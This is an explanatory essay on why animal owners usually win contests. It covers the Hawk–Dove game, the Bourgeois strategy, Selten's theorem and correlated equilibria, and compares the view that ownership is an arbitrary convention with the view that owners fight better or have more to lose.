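# Why Owners Win: Ownership Conventions and the Bourgeois Strategy in Evolutionary Game Theory

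## The Hawk–Dove game and the strategy that respects ownership

In many animal species, the individual that already holds a territory, a mate or a piece of food usually keeps it when a rival turns up, often without a fight. Hamadryas baboons, a species in which one male holds one or several females for himself, are an example. The primatologist Hans Kummer put a male and a female who had never met into an enclosure and gave them fifteen minutes to form a bond. Then he let in a second male, who had been able to watch the pair. The second male avoided conflict, and the first male kept the female. Kummer later repeated the experiment with a different female and the two males' roles reversed. Again, the male who arrived first kept the female.

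The swap matters because if strength alone decided such meetings, the same male should have won both times. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, treat the experiment as a clear case of a contest decided almost entirely by who got there first, though they add that the first male may have had slightly more at stake, since he had already spent effort on the female. These baboons do fight over females in other circumstances. When a male disappears from a wild troop, other males take over his females, and if he returns, he and the new holders fight over them.

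Biologists call the first arrival's advantage the prior-residence effect. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, found reports of it in animals from sea urchins to mammals. Sometimes owners win most of the fights, and sometimes nobody challenges them. The lack of challenges is harder to explain. A male who walks away from a female leaves no offspring with her, so natural selection should favour males who challenge the owner, unless walking away benefits them in some less obvious way.

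In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed that animals limit their aggression towards their own kind because restraint benefits the individual. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had thought that it served the survival of the species, but a male who ignored the restraint would benefit from everyone else's, and his sons would inherit the habit. Maynard Smith and Price borrowed their method from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Later writers often credit their paper with the Hawk–Dove game. Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that this is not strictly correct, because the 1973 paper was mainly a computer simulation of five more complicated fighting rules. The Hawk–Dove game makes the same kind of argument with a much simpler model, and almost everything written since about respect for ownership starts from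 it.

### The game without owners

Two individuals compete for a resource. Gaining it raises an individual's expected number of offspring by V, and losing a fight lowers it by C. Each individual plays either Hawk or Dove. A Hawk escalates and continues until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates.

If two Hawks meet, they fight. Each is equally likely to gain V or lose C, so each expects (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the resource and gains V, while the Dove leaves unhurt with 0. (A payoff of 0 means that the animal's expected number of offspring doesn't change, not that it has none.) If two Doves meet, one eventually gives way. Each is equally likely to be the one that stays, so each expects V/2.

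Take V = 4 and C = 10, so that an injury costs two and a half times what the resource is worth.

| Payoff to the individual on the left | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

In a population of Doves, each member gains an average of 2 per contest. A single Hawk among them gains 4 every time, so its descendants multiply. Doves can also invade a population of Hawks, because Hawks lose an average of 3 per contest against each other, while a lone Dove among them gets 0.

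What remains is to find a way of behaving that no newcomer can exploit. Maynard Smith and Price called this an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to an individual playing strategy I against an opponent playing J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
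- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, almost every opponent plays I, so performance against I matters most. If J does exactly as well as I in those contests, the few contests against J break the tie. In economics, a strategy that does at least as well against itself as any alternative does is said to be in Nash equilibrium with itself. Biologists added the tie-break. Maynard Smith and Parker caution that a strategy is an ESS only relative to a specified set of alternatives, so adding a new option may change the answer, as it does below.

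Neither Hawk nor Dove passes the test when V is below C. A mixed strategy, one that chooses between the two at random with fixed probabilities, can pass it. Suppose everyone plays Hawk with probability p. For this to last, Hawk and Dove must earn the same against the population, since otherwise individuals who always played the better of the two would spread. So

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

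which simplifies to p = V/C. With V = 4 and C = 10, individuals play Hawk 40% of the time. A Hawk then averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove averages 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

Equal payoffs show only that the population is balanced, not that it would return to balance after a disturbance. The tie-break settles that. Let J be a strategy that plays Hawk with some other probability q. Working through the payoffs gives

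E(I, J) − E(J, J) = (C/2)(p − q)²,

and a square is positive whenever q differs from p. Against a pure Dove, for instance, the 40% strategy earns 2.8 where another Dove would earn 2. Against a pure Hawk it loses 1.2 where another Hawk would lose 3. So the mixture is an ESS. It could take either of two forms in nature: every individual might vary its behaviour from one contest to the next, or 40% of individuals might be lifelong Hawks and the rest lifelong Doves. The arithmetic is the same.

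This explains, without any appeal to the good of the species, why animals often hold back. Fights still lower the average payoff, though. Two Hawks meet in 16% of contests (0.4 × 0.4), and one contestant loses 10 in each of those fights. Averaged over both contestants in all contests, that is a loss of 0.8 each, which accounts for the whole gap between the 1.2 that these animals get and the 2 that a population of Doves would get. If V exceeds C, there is no mixture and everyone escalates, because fighting is better than retreating even against an opponent certain to be a Hawk.

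The game as described so far cannot explain the behavior of Kummer's baboons, because it does not distinguish the male who arrived first from the one who arrived second.

### Adding an owner and an intruder

Suppose each contest is between an owner and an intruder. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, assumes that both contestants know for certain which role they have and can take the same actions. He also assumes, to begin with, that ownership affects neither the value of the resource nor the chance of winning a fight. Biologists call ownership in this case an uncorrelated asymmetry. Suppose also that each individual is the owner in half of its contests and the intruder in the other half, whatever its strategy.

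A strategy now has to specify what to do in each role. Hawk and Dove are still available, as strategies that prescribe the same behavior in both roles. The strategy that Maynard Smith calls Bourgeois is "If owner, Hawk; if intruder, Dove". Anti-Bourgeois, which many papers call the paradoxical strategy, is to play Dove as owner and Hawk as intruder.

Each payoff in the table is an average over the two roles, owner and intruder. For example, a Hawk in a population of Bourgeois individuals is the owner half the time, and it gains 4 because the Bourgeois intruder retreats. The other half of the time, the Hawk is the intruder, the Bourgeois owner fights back, and the Hawk loses 3 on average. Its expected payoff is therefore (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5.

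| Payoff to the individual on the left | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois | Against Anti-Bourgeois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Anti-Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 2 |

The column headed "Against Bourgeois" shows the average payoffs when nearly everyone respects ownership. A Bourgeois individual gains 4 as owner and 0 as intruder, so it averages 2. A Dove also gains 0 as intruder, but as owner it only displays. The Bourgeois intruder displays back, and the Dove loses the resource half the time, so it averages 1. A Hawk averages 0.5. Anti-Bourgeois does worst, at −0.5, because as intruder it attacks owners that will fight back, and as owner it shares with intruders that would have left if attacked.

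Against Bourgeois, Bourgeois itself scores higher than every alternative in the table, so the tie-break isn't needed. Strategies that randomise do no better. An owner facing a Bourgeois intruder gets 4 by playing Hawk and 2 by playing Dove, so any chance of playing Dove lowers its payoff. An intruder facing a Bourgeois owner gets −3 by playing Hawk and 0 by playing Dove, so it loses by any chance of playing Hawk. Only the second comparison depends on C. The intruder does better to retreat when (V − C)/2 is negative, which means V is less than C, and this is the whole condition for Bourgeois to be an ESS. If the resource were worth 12 and C were still 10, an intruder would gain 1 on average by attacking a determined owner, and respect for ownership would give way to universal fighting.

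The intruder retreats because, given what owners do, it can expect a worse payoff from fighting. It isn't hoping to be repaid when it is an owner itself. The even split of roles affects the averages in the table, but an animal that was the intruder in every contest of its life would still do better with 0 from retreating than with −3 from fighting.

Bourgeois individuals average a payoff of 2, the same as a population of Doves, because nobody gets hurt in either population. Hawks can invade a population of Doves but not a Bourgeois one, where each resource has a defender.

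The mixture of 40% Hawk and 60% Dove stops being an ESS once animals can tell owner from intruder, because they can then use that difference to choose how to act instead of choosing at random. A rare Bourgeois individual earns 1.2 against the mixers, exactly what they earn against one another, so its advantage depends on how each type does against Bourgeois opponents. Against such an opponent, a mixer averages 0.8 and another Bourgeois individual averages 2. Bourgeois therefore has an edge as soon as Bourgeois individuals sometimes meet each other. In a population of 10% Bourgeois individuals and 90% mixers, Bourgeois individuals average 1.28 and mixers average 1.16.

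### The opposite rule works just as well

Unfortunately, everything in the last few paragraphs is equally true of Anti-Bourgeois. Swapping the names Bourgeois and Anti-Bourgeois in both the rows and columns of the table leaves every number unchanged. In a population where owners give way and intruders take over, an Anti-Bourgeois individual averages 2, a Dove 1, a Hawk 0.5 and a Bourgeois individual −0.5. An owner that stands its ground there loses 3 on average, because the intruder always attacks, while an owner that leaves loses nothing. Anti-Bourgeois is an ESS under the same condition, V less than C, and it can invade the 40% mixture with the same advantage.

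In this model, the rule that is already more common wins out. If 60% of a population play Bourgeois and 40% play Anti-Bourgeois, Bourgeois players average 1 and Anti-Bourgeois players average 0.5, so Anti-Bourgeois declines. If the percentages are reversed, Bourgeois declines. The game explains why owners and intruders would follow some rule that tells one of them to yield, but not why the rule nearly always favours the owner in nature.

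The symmetry between Bourgeois and Anti-Bourgeois does not depend on the particular payoffs or on the crude choice between fighting and displaying. A worked example from the College of the Holy Cross uses a resource worth 50 and gives two Doves who meet 15 each, less than an even share. In a Bourgeois population, Bourgeois individuals average 25, while a Hawk would average 12.5 and a Dove 7.5. The example leaves out Anti-Bourgeois, but the same method gives it −5 in that population. As before, the same result holds with Bourgeois and Anti-Bourgeois swapped.

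Maynard Smith and Parker report the same pair of solutions for a different game, the war of attrition, in which neither side can injure the other. Both display, using up more and more time and energy, until one gives up. If the contestants have no roles, the stable outcome is for individuals to vary at random in how long they persist. Two rules are stable when one is the owner and the other the intruder. Under the first, owners are ready to persist past the point where their losses exceed V, and intruders leave at once. An intruder could outlast such an owner only by losing more than the resource is worth. Under the second rule, intruders are the ones ready to persist and owners leave at once.

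In all these models, "owner" means only the individual in possession. Possession is actual control of a thing, whereas property is a claim to it that others recognise even when the claimant is not holding it. Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership*, using the terms possession and ownership. A result about possession does not necessarily apply to property, or the reverse.

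### The rival explanations

There are several accounts of why owners win. Maynard Smith and Parker argue that being there first can settle a contest by itself, as an arbitrary rule that saves both sides a fight. Others hold that owners win because they are better fighters or have more to lose. Kokko and colleagues consider the whole population, where births, deaths and vacant territories change what an intruder gains by waiting. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that human property rests on a convention, a view game theorists have since restated in their own terms. Eswaran and Neary, in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, contend that evolution built a sense of ownership into human nature, and that legal and philosophical doctrines of property codify it.

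## The view that ownership is an arbitrary rule for avoiding fights

On this view, an owner can win simply because both animals can see who got there first, even if the owner is no stronger than the intruder and wants the resource no more. Maynard Smith and Parker reached this conclusion by sorting the ways in which two contestants can differ. One may have more to gain by winning, or it may have higher resource-holding power (RHP), meaning that it is more likely to win an all-out fight. A difference that affects neither the gain from winning nor RHP is called an uncorrelated asymmetry.

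Maynard Smith and Parker claimed that ownership could settle contests even if owners had no advantage, though they did not deny that owners have advantages. They gave no example of a perfectly uncorrelated asymmetry because they doubted that one exists. An owner may, for instance, have spent time exploring its territory, or may hold the better position for a fight. They studied the case anyway because if a difference with no effect on strength or stakes can settle a contest, a difference with a small effect can too. This answers the objection that when owners are only slightly stronger than intruders, or have only slightly more to lose, neither that small difference nor a convention can be what makes intruders leave.

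The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that both contestants know for certain who is the owner. If neither knew, ownership could not influence what they do, and if they knew only roughly, the analysis would become much harder. The second is that the genes for how to behave in each role are independent of the genes that affect how often an animal has that role. Suppose that animals settled contests by skin colour instead. Individuals of the winning colour would leave more offspring, and the colour itself would spread. Ownership is less like this, since the same animal can be an owner one day and an intruder the next. (For animals that a rule would condemn to lose every time, Grafen later argued, there may be no incentive to respect it.)

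When V is less than C, the best reply to a Hawk is to play Dove, and the best reply to a Dove is to play Hawk, so each contestant needs a good guide to what the other will do. Relative size could provide one, but so could a difference with no bearing on fighting, such as ownership, as long as both contestants can see it and other animals already act on it. Once owners fight and intruders retreat, natural selection preserves both behaviors, because each is the best reply to the other.

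Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, looked back on the joint paper and compared the result to animals tossing a coin to decide the winner. He suspected that biologists cited the paper so often partly because they wanted to prove it wrong by showing that owners value the resource more. Sometimes owners do, he wrote, but this is usually irrelevant because ownership would settle the contest anyway. That seems too strong, because the model shows only that owners can win without valuing the resource more. In a species where owners do have more to lose, that may still be why they win, and we can't tell from the model whether it is.

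Besides Kummer's baboons, Maynard Smith and Parker's best evidence was an unpublished experiment on a Californian swallowtail butterfly, *Papilio zelicaon*. Males occupy hilltops, where virgin females come to mate, and there are more males than hilltops. When a strange male arrives, the occupant challenges him, and the newcomer leaves without a long contest. A biologist named Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on the other days. After two weeks, he released both on the same day. They fought for a long time and damaged each other before one withdrew.

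One would expect this if each male was following the rule "fight if you are the owner" and each took himself to be the owner. Maynard Smith and Parker saw no obvious reason why holding a hilltop should make a male a better fighter or make the hilltop worth more to him. But two weeks of use might have raised its value to both males, which would also explain why both fought hard. The experiment shows that prior occupancy matters, but it doesn't fully distinguish the convention from rival explanations.

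### How the rule can spread among animals that ignore it

A rule that is stable once everyone follows it may still be unable to spread when few do. The starting population here is at the mixed ESS, where animals ignore ownership and play Hawk 40% of the time (with V = 4 and C = 10, as before). The previous section gave the average payoffs when a few Bourgeois individuals appear in this population. Splitting those averages by role shows how much owners and intruders each contribute.

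| Payoff to the first-named individual | As owner | As intruder | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixer against mixer | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bourgeois against mixer | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Mixer against Bourgeois | 2.8 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Bourgeois against Bourgeois | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Hawk and Dove both earn 1.2 against a mixer, so a Bourgeois individual, which always plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder, also earns 1.2. Against a Bourgeois opponent, a mixer does much worse than another Bourgeois individual would. As owner, the mixer sometimes displays to an intruder that would have fled from an attack, so it gets 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 instead of 4. As intruder, it attacks 40% of the time and loses an average of 3 when it does, because the owner always fights, so its expected payoff is −1.2 instead of 0.

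If a fraction ε of the population is Bourgeois, Bourgeois individuals average 1.2 + 0.8ε per contest and mixers average 1.2 − 0.4ε. The Bourgeois advantage of 1.2ε is positive however small ε is, but it is only 0.0012 when one individual in a thousand is Bourgeois. At first, therefore, the rule's survival depends more on luck than on selection, though selection grows stronger as the rule spreads.

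Anti-Bourgeois individuals can stop Bourgeois from displacing the mixers. A Bourgeois individual earns −0.5 against an Anti-Bourgeois one. If both types are equally common, a Bourgeois individual averages 0.75 against the two, slightly less than the 0.8 that a mixer gets, and the same goes for Anti-Bourgeois. Neither rule can then gain on the mixers. One rule has an edge over them only if it outnumbers the other by a little more than 8%, but chance alone will often produce such a difference when both types are rare.

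### Selten's theorem

The economist Reinhard Selten proved that every mixture has this weakness, whatever the payoffs. If two opponents always have different roles, an ESS must be a pure strategy, which prescribes one definite action in each role. He published the proof as a working paper, Selten (1978), *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*, and as a journal article in 1980.

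To see why, let I be a strategy under which owners behave in some way x and intruders in some way y. Write A(x, y) for the owner's payoff in such a contest and B(x, y) for the intruder's. Each individual has each role half the time, so

E(I, I) = ½A(x, y) + ½B(x, y).

Suppose that x is a mixture of Hawk and Dove, and that I is nevertheless an ESS.

1. Hawk and Dove must earn an owner the same against y. If one of them earned more, a mutant that always chose it as owner, and copied I as intruder, would do better than I in a population of I.
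2. Now take the mutant J, which always plays Hawk as owner and behaves as y when it is the intruder. By step 1, A(Hawk, y) = A(x, y). So E(J, I) = E(I, I), and the first ESS condition fails. To be an ESS, I must pass the tie-break: E(I, J) > E(J, J).
3. Write out both sides. E(I, J) = ½A(x, y) + ½B(Hawk, y), and E(J, J) = ½A(Hawk, y) + ½B(Hawk, y). The second terms are identical and the first terms are equal by step 1. So E(I, J) = E(J, J), the tie-break fails too, and I is not an ESS after all.

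The same steps work for a strategy that randomises as intruder, or for a choice among more than two actions.

The proof works because a J mutant never faces an opponent that is using the mutant behavior. J behaves unusually only as an owner, an owner's opponent is always an intruder, and J intruders act like everybody else. In the game without roles, mutants that played Hawk too often would sometimes meet and injure each other. That penalty kept the 40% mixture stable, and it disappears once the contestants have roles.

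Suppose J always plays Hawk as owner and plays Hawk 40% of the time as intruder. Against the mixers it earns 1.2, as they do. Against J, both a mixer and another J earn 1.2 as owner and −1.2 as intruder, for an average of 0. Selection therefore neither favours nor opposes J, so its share of the population can drift upwards. If that share reaches 10%, owners play Hawk 46% of the time on average, and an intruder earns 1.08 by playing Dove but only 0.78 by playing Hawk. Selection then favours intruders that retreat more often, which in turn favours owners that fight more often.

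### Why the ESS must be a strict equilibrium

The argument also rules out any strategy that has an equally good alternative. Suppose another action in one role does as well against the population as the usual action. A mutant that takes this alternative and changes nothing else ties with the population on both ESS conditions, so the usual strategy isn't an ESS. In an ESS, the action in each role must therefore be strictly better than every other action against what opponents do in the other role. Game theorists call this a strict Nash equilibrium. Geritz (2011) proves in the lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* that the two ideas coincide when opponents always have different roles. The converse is easier to prove, because if every change of action in either role lowers a mutant's payoff, the mutant fails the first ESS condition and there is no tie to break.

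That makes the Hawk–Dove game with owners easy to solve, since there are only four pure strategies to check. The answers for V below C and V above C are the ones already given. Geritz adds that if V equals C, an intruder facing a Hawk gets 0 whether it fights or retreats, so no strategy is a strict equilibrium and there is no ESS.

The theorem rules out any stable population in which owners or intruders randomise, provided that roles never coincide. It doesn't guarantee that a stable population exists. It holds whether or not ownership is correlated with strength, because A and B can be any payoffs.

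### When both contestants think they are the owner

The theorem requires that opponents never share a role, but it does not require perfect knowledge. As Selten allowed, an animal may know its own role and be unsure of its opponent's. For the theorem, an animal's role is the one it acts on, so if two animals can both believe they own the same hilltop, they can share a role, and the proof fails at step 3. A mutant that fights more often when it believes itself the owner will then sometimes meet another such mutant that believes the same thing. The penalty for excess fighting returns, and a mixture can be stable again.

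Maynard Smith and Parker's paper contains an example, although they devised it to study animals that make themselves look bigger than they are. Each contestant can see whether it is larger than its opponent, smaller, or the same size, and the larger animal always wins a fight. The stable strategy is to play Hawk when larger, Dove when smaller, and Hawk with probability V/C when the two are equal. Behaviour is pure in the larger and smaller roles, which two opponents can't share, while the earlier 40% mixture remains in the equal role, which they always share.

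So the theorem doesn't rule out unpredictable behaviour when real animals dispute territories. Gilbert's butterflies show that two owners can come into conflict, and Maynard Smith and Parker expected escalated fights wherever contestants have imperfect information about the difference between them. *Evolution and mixed strategies* (2001) shows that behaviour close to a mixed equilibrium is likely to persist if individuals often misjudge their roles and small variations in payoffs matter more by comparison. Biologists have since modelled mistakes about ownership in particular, and these models bear on why the opposite rule is rare.

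### Ownership as a shared signal

Maynard Smith's coin toss has an exact counterpart in economics, the correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. An outside device picks a combination of signals at random and shows each player its own signal. Each player has a rule for what to do on seeing each signal. The rules form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from its rule, given what it can infer from its own signal about what the others will do. The equilibrium is strict if every departure makes the player worse off.

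Two players of the Hawk–Dove game can toss a coin to decide which of them plays Hawk and which plays Dove. The player assigned Dove gets 0 and would get −3 by playing Hawk. The player assigned Hawk gets 4 and would get 2 by playing Dove. So both do best to follow the toss, even though it doesn't change the payoffs and no one is punished for ignoring it. Each averages 2, compared with 1.2 if they randomise independently. Herrmann and Skyrms (2025), in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, describe respect for ownership as the same arrangement, with possession in place of the coin.

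*Correlated Equilibrium and Evolutionary Stability in 3-Player Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023) credits Martin Cripps with connecting stable rules to correlated equilibria in 1991, for contests with roles in the spirit of Selten's. Avi Shmida and Bezalel Peleg established the connection for Selten's own model, in cases where the roles don't affect the payoffs. They looked at how often each combination of actions occurs in a population at an ESS. These frequencies always form a strict, symmetric correlated equilibrium of the game without roles, and every such equilibrium can arise from an ESS under some set of roles. Symmetric means that swapping the two players leaves the probabilities unchanged, as it should when either animal might have been the owner.

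The 40% mixture is also a correlated equilibrium, though a trivial one in which each player's signal carries no information about the other's. It isn't strict, because Hawk and Dove do equally well, so Shmida and Peleg don't list it.

The list includes some less obvious patterns. In one example, there are three roles, any two of which are equally likely to meet, and an animal knows its own role but not its opponent's. Animals in the first role play Hawk, and those in the second and third play Dove. An animal in the first role always faces a Dove, so it does best to play Hawk. An animal in the second or third role is equally likely to face a Hawk or a Dove, so it does better playing Dove, with an expected payoff of 1, than playing Hawk, with an expected payoff of 0.5. This pattern is an ESS because opponents never share a role and each role's action is strictly best. Neither side attacks in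 a third of contests, so a convention can prevent fights without determining a winner every time.

Bourgeois and Anti-Bourgeois are the same correlated equilibrium. Under both rules, one contestant plays Hawk and the other Dove, and each is equally likely to be the Hawk. The rules differ only in which signal goes with which action. Correlated equilibrium therefore explains very well why animals would use ownership as a signal, but it can't explain why they would read the signal in the owner's favour.

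All these results also assume that the signal comes from outside and that the players can't tamper with it. Koch (2008), in *Evolution and Correlated Equilibrium*, considers players who can replace the process that produces the signals. If a pattern of play is stable and no group of players wants to replace that process, then for nearly all games the pattern must be a strict Nash equilibrium of the game without signals. Animals can't change which of them arrived first, which may be part of why ownership is a good signal. But they can put more effort into finding vacant territories, and the models above leave that out.

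### What happens away from equilibrium

Evolution would keep a population at an ESS, but it might not bring the population there. Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, studied this with the replicator equation, in which each type grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. They traced how a mix of four types, which in the ownership game are Hawk, Dove, Bourgeois and Anti-Bourgeois, changes from every possible starting point.

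When injuries are severe enough, almost every starting point leads to a population that is all Bourgeois or all Anti-Bourgeois. The exceptions form a surface that separates the starting points leading to each outcome. A population on that surface moves towards a mixed equilibrium, but the slightest push off the surface sends it towards one of the two rules. Mathematicians call this kind of equilibrium a saddle.

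With V = 4, C = 10 and evenly matched fighters, whichever of Bourgeois and Anti-Bourgeois is more common wins. Adding Hawks and Doves, in any number, doesn't change this, because the two rules earn the same as each other against Hawks, and also against Doves.

This doesn't depend on Maynard Smith and Parker's idealisation of a perfectly uncorrelated asymmetry, either. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues let the probability that owners win a fight differ from one half, and let the resource be worth different amounts to the two sides. If it is worth 4 to both and an injury costs 10, their conditions for both conventions to be stable, owners always keeping the resource or always giving way, hold as long as owners would win between about 29% and 71% of fights. Within that range, a population in which owners always give way would be stable even if owners were clearly the better fighters.

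The replicator equation is only one account of how behaviour changes. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (2021) reports that if owners and intruders come from two separate populations, any process that makes the action with the higher payoff more common leads, from almost any start, to one side always yielding. The paper focuses on an exception, in which players who judge by small samples can go on mixing. The general result is probably the better guide to natural selection in large populations, but it is less secure for creatures that learn from a handful of encounters.

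### Which rule, and which difference?

Selten's theorem doesn't determine which role fights and which yields, or explain why animals should use ownership to tell the roles apart. Herrmann and Skyrms quote the mathematician Ilan Eshel, who pointed out that people could give priority to whoever has the longest thumb. In the basic model, this rule would be just as stable as respect for ownership and would prevent just as many fights. Eshel concluded that game theory alone can't explain any particular rule, and that one also needs to know the population's history.

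In the war of attrition, both sides display until one gives up. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) assumed that each contestant knows how much it values the prize but not how much its opponent does. They found a continuum of equilibria in which the two sides behave differently, even if the only visible difference between them has no effect on payoffs.

Herrmann and Skyrms tried to add history to the model. Their simulated population begins with one Hawk and one Dove. Every individual has an endless list of visible traits, such as thumb length or plumage brightness, that have nothing to do with fighting. From time to time a mutant appears with a new rule based on one trait, which the population may not have used before. The rule is either "play Hawk if my trait is larger than yours, otherwise Dove" or the reverse. Individuals reproduce according to their payoffs in a Hawk–Dove game. Two Hawks get 0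 each, two Doves get 2 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 3 and the Dove gets 1.

In this model, the only evolutionarily stable states are those in which everyone follows the same rule about the same trait. The simulated populations were slow to reach such a state. A single rule made up more than three quarters of the population in 5.6% of runs after 100 rounds, and in 26.2% after 600. Nobody dies in the model, so old strategies shrink only as a share of a growing population, which presumably slows a rule's takeover. Being invented early helped a rule, but of the rules that took over, 40.6% were not the first to appear, and 21.2% were third or later. If ownership were just one more trait on the list, different species should have settled on very different rules, with intruders favoured about as often as owners.

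## The view that owners win because they fight better or have more to lose

Unlike thumb length, ownership tends to go along with other differences between animals. If owners are usually the better fighters, or usually have more to lose, intruders have more reason to leave than owners do. Leimar and McNamara, who reviewed fifty years of research, think this is probably the main reason owners win.

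### How owners come to differ from intruders

The biologist Geoff Parker introduced the term resource-holding power (RHP) in 1974. An encyclopedia entry, *Resource Holding Potential* (2018), lists size, weapons, physiological condition and experience of earlier contests as factors that affect RHP. It counts strength as an offensive trait and stamina as a defensive one, and notes that some biologists would add boldness to the list.

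Parker suggested that strong animals accumulate as owners, and Leimar and Enquist made a similar argument in 1984. Suppose, for example, that half of all animals are strong and half are weak, that a strong animal always beats a weak one, and that other fights are even. Territories initially go to whoever finds them, so half of the first owners are strong. Each owner then fights one challenger, chosen at random. A territory ends up with a weak owner only if both contestants were weak, which happens a quarter of the time. After one round, 75% of owners are strong, compared with 25% of the losers. If the losers then challenge owners at random, they win only a quarter of their fights.

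An intruder that can't judge strength directly could therefore use ownership as a clue. With V = 4 and C = 10, it would expect to lose 6.5 by attacking, compared with 3 in an even fight. Even with V = 12, when evenly matched animals would all fight, it would expect to lose 4.5. Attacking would pay off only if V were more than three times C, so this kind of sorting can protect owners where a convention alone would fail. An intruder that knows it is strong would win 62.5% of its fights, so with V = 12 it should attack.

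But this sorting of stronger animals into ownership depends on fights. If every intruder retreated, territories would go to whoever found them vacant, and ownership would gradually stop indicating strength. This explanation therefore works best where some intruders still challenge owners.

Animals may also learn about each other's strength directly. According to Leimar and McNamara, Parker argued that the safer early stages of a contest, such as pushing with antlers, evolve to show which animal would win a dangerous fight. Escalation is then most likely between animals so similar in strength that the early stages don't show which would win. Leimar and Enquist used a model in which each exchange gives the contestants a noisy estimate of their relative strength, and repeated exchanges gradually make that estimate more accurate.

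Holding a place can itself make an animal a better fighter. Kokko and colleagues cite studies in which animals defending burrows had the better fighting position, and one in which resident butterflies were warmer than their challengers. An animal moved elsewhere keeps its strength but loses advantages tied to the place, such as the benefit of a burrow entrance. Kummer's swap of the two baboons is therefore evidence against accumulated strength as the explanation, but not against advantages that come with possession.

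Finally, a place may become worth more to its owner. Besides exploring it, an owner may have built a nest or settled boundaries with its neighbours, as Maynard Smith and Parker point out. This effort matters only because the owner would have to repeat it elsewhere, whereas the intruder has to start from scratch in either place.

Settled boundaries are valuable because neighbours who know each other fight less. Territory owners respond less aggressively to a neighbour than to a stranger, which biologists call the "dear enemy" effect. *Dear Enemies Elicit Lower Androgen Responses to Territorial Challenges than Unfamiliar Intruders* describes several possible reasons. Neighbours may be less likely to misjudge which of them would win, or may already know each other's RHP, so they need not fight to learn it. A stranger without a territory is also more dangerous, because it may take the whole territory.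 An owner that moved would presumably have to establish these relations again.

*The Decision to Fight or Flee* reviews laboratory experiments in which submissive male field crickets became highly aggressive after occupying an artificial shelter, and often beat aggressive intruders. The effect appeared after two minutes of occupancy and peaked after fifteen. It declined fifteen minutes after the experimenters removed the shelter. A cricket is unlikely to become much stronger in two minutes, so possession probably makes it willing to fight harder.

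Possession can become less valuable with time. A male dung fly guards a female while she lays her eggs, and each egg she lays leaves one fewer for a rival to fertilize. *Dung fly struggles* reports that owners persisted less in fights the longer they had been guarding. Attackers' persistence didn't depend on how many eggs the female still carried, apparently because they couldn't tell. So an owner may differ from an intruder in what it knows about the resource as well as in what it stands to lose.

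One of these explanations can hold without the other. In experiments on a territorial dragon lizard, *Ctenophorus decresii*, residents were more likely to win even against larger intruders. *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome* reports that the design ruled out the possibility that residents were simply superior males, and controlled for body temperature and diet. Many contests escalated to wrestling, so the intruders weren't simply deferring to the owner. The likely remaining explanations are that residents knew the territory or had more to lose.

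### How big a difference is enough?

The opposite rule may be stable even when owners have more to lose. It isn't stable in a teaching example from Emory University, where the resource is worth 9 to an intruder and 12.5 to its owner, and the loser of a fight loses 12.

An owner facing an intruder that is certain to fight expects (12.5 − 12)/2 = 0.25 from fighting back and 0 from leaving, so the owner should fight whatever the intruder does. The intruder then expects (9 − 12)/2 = −1.5 from fighting and should retreat. A population that starts with almost all owners yielding and almost all intruders attacking will still end up with owners fighting and intruders leaving.

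If the resource were worth only 10 to the owner, however, an owner facing a determined intruder would lose an average of 1 by fighting. It would do better to leave, so Anti-Bourgeois would be stable again. In the Hawk–Dove game, a modest difference in value makes the two rules unequal but leaves both stable. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues found that the same is true of a modest difference in fighting ability.

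### Comparing value with the rate of cost

An owner might have more to lose but be the weaker fighter. Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, used the war of attrition, a contest of persistence, to work out what animals should do when both differences matter.

V is what the resource is worth to an animal, and K is the rate at which the animal's losses build up during the contest. Parker (2019) explains in *So we all choose our own assessment rules?* that fighting ability (RHP) governs how these losses build up, so RHP affects K. Under Parker and Rubenstein's rule, an animal fights if its V/K is higher than its opponent's and retreats if it is lower. The ratio is the time an animal could keep going before its losses equalled the value of the resource.

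Suppose a territory is worth 6 to its owner and 4 to an intruder. The owner is the weaker fighter and loses 2 a minute, while the intruder loses 1. The ratio of value to rate of loss is 6/2 = 3 minutes for the owner and 4/1 = 4 minutes for the intruder, so the owner should leave, although it has more to lose. If the owner lost only 1.2 a minute, its ratio would be 5 minutes, and the intruder should leave even though it is still the better fighter.

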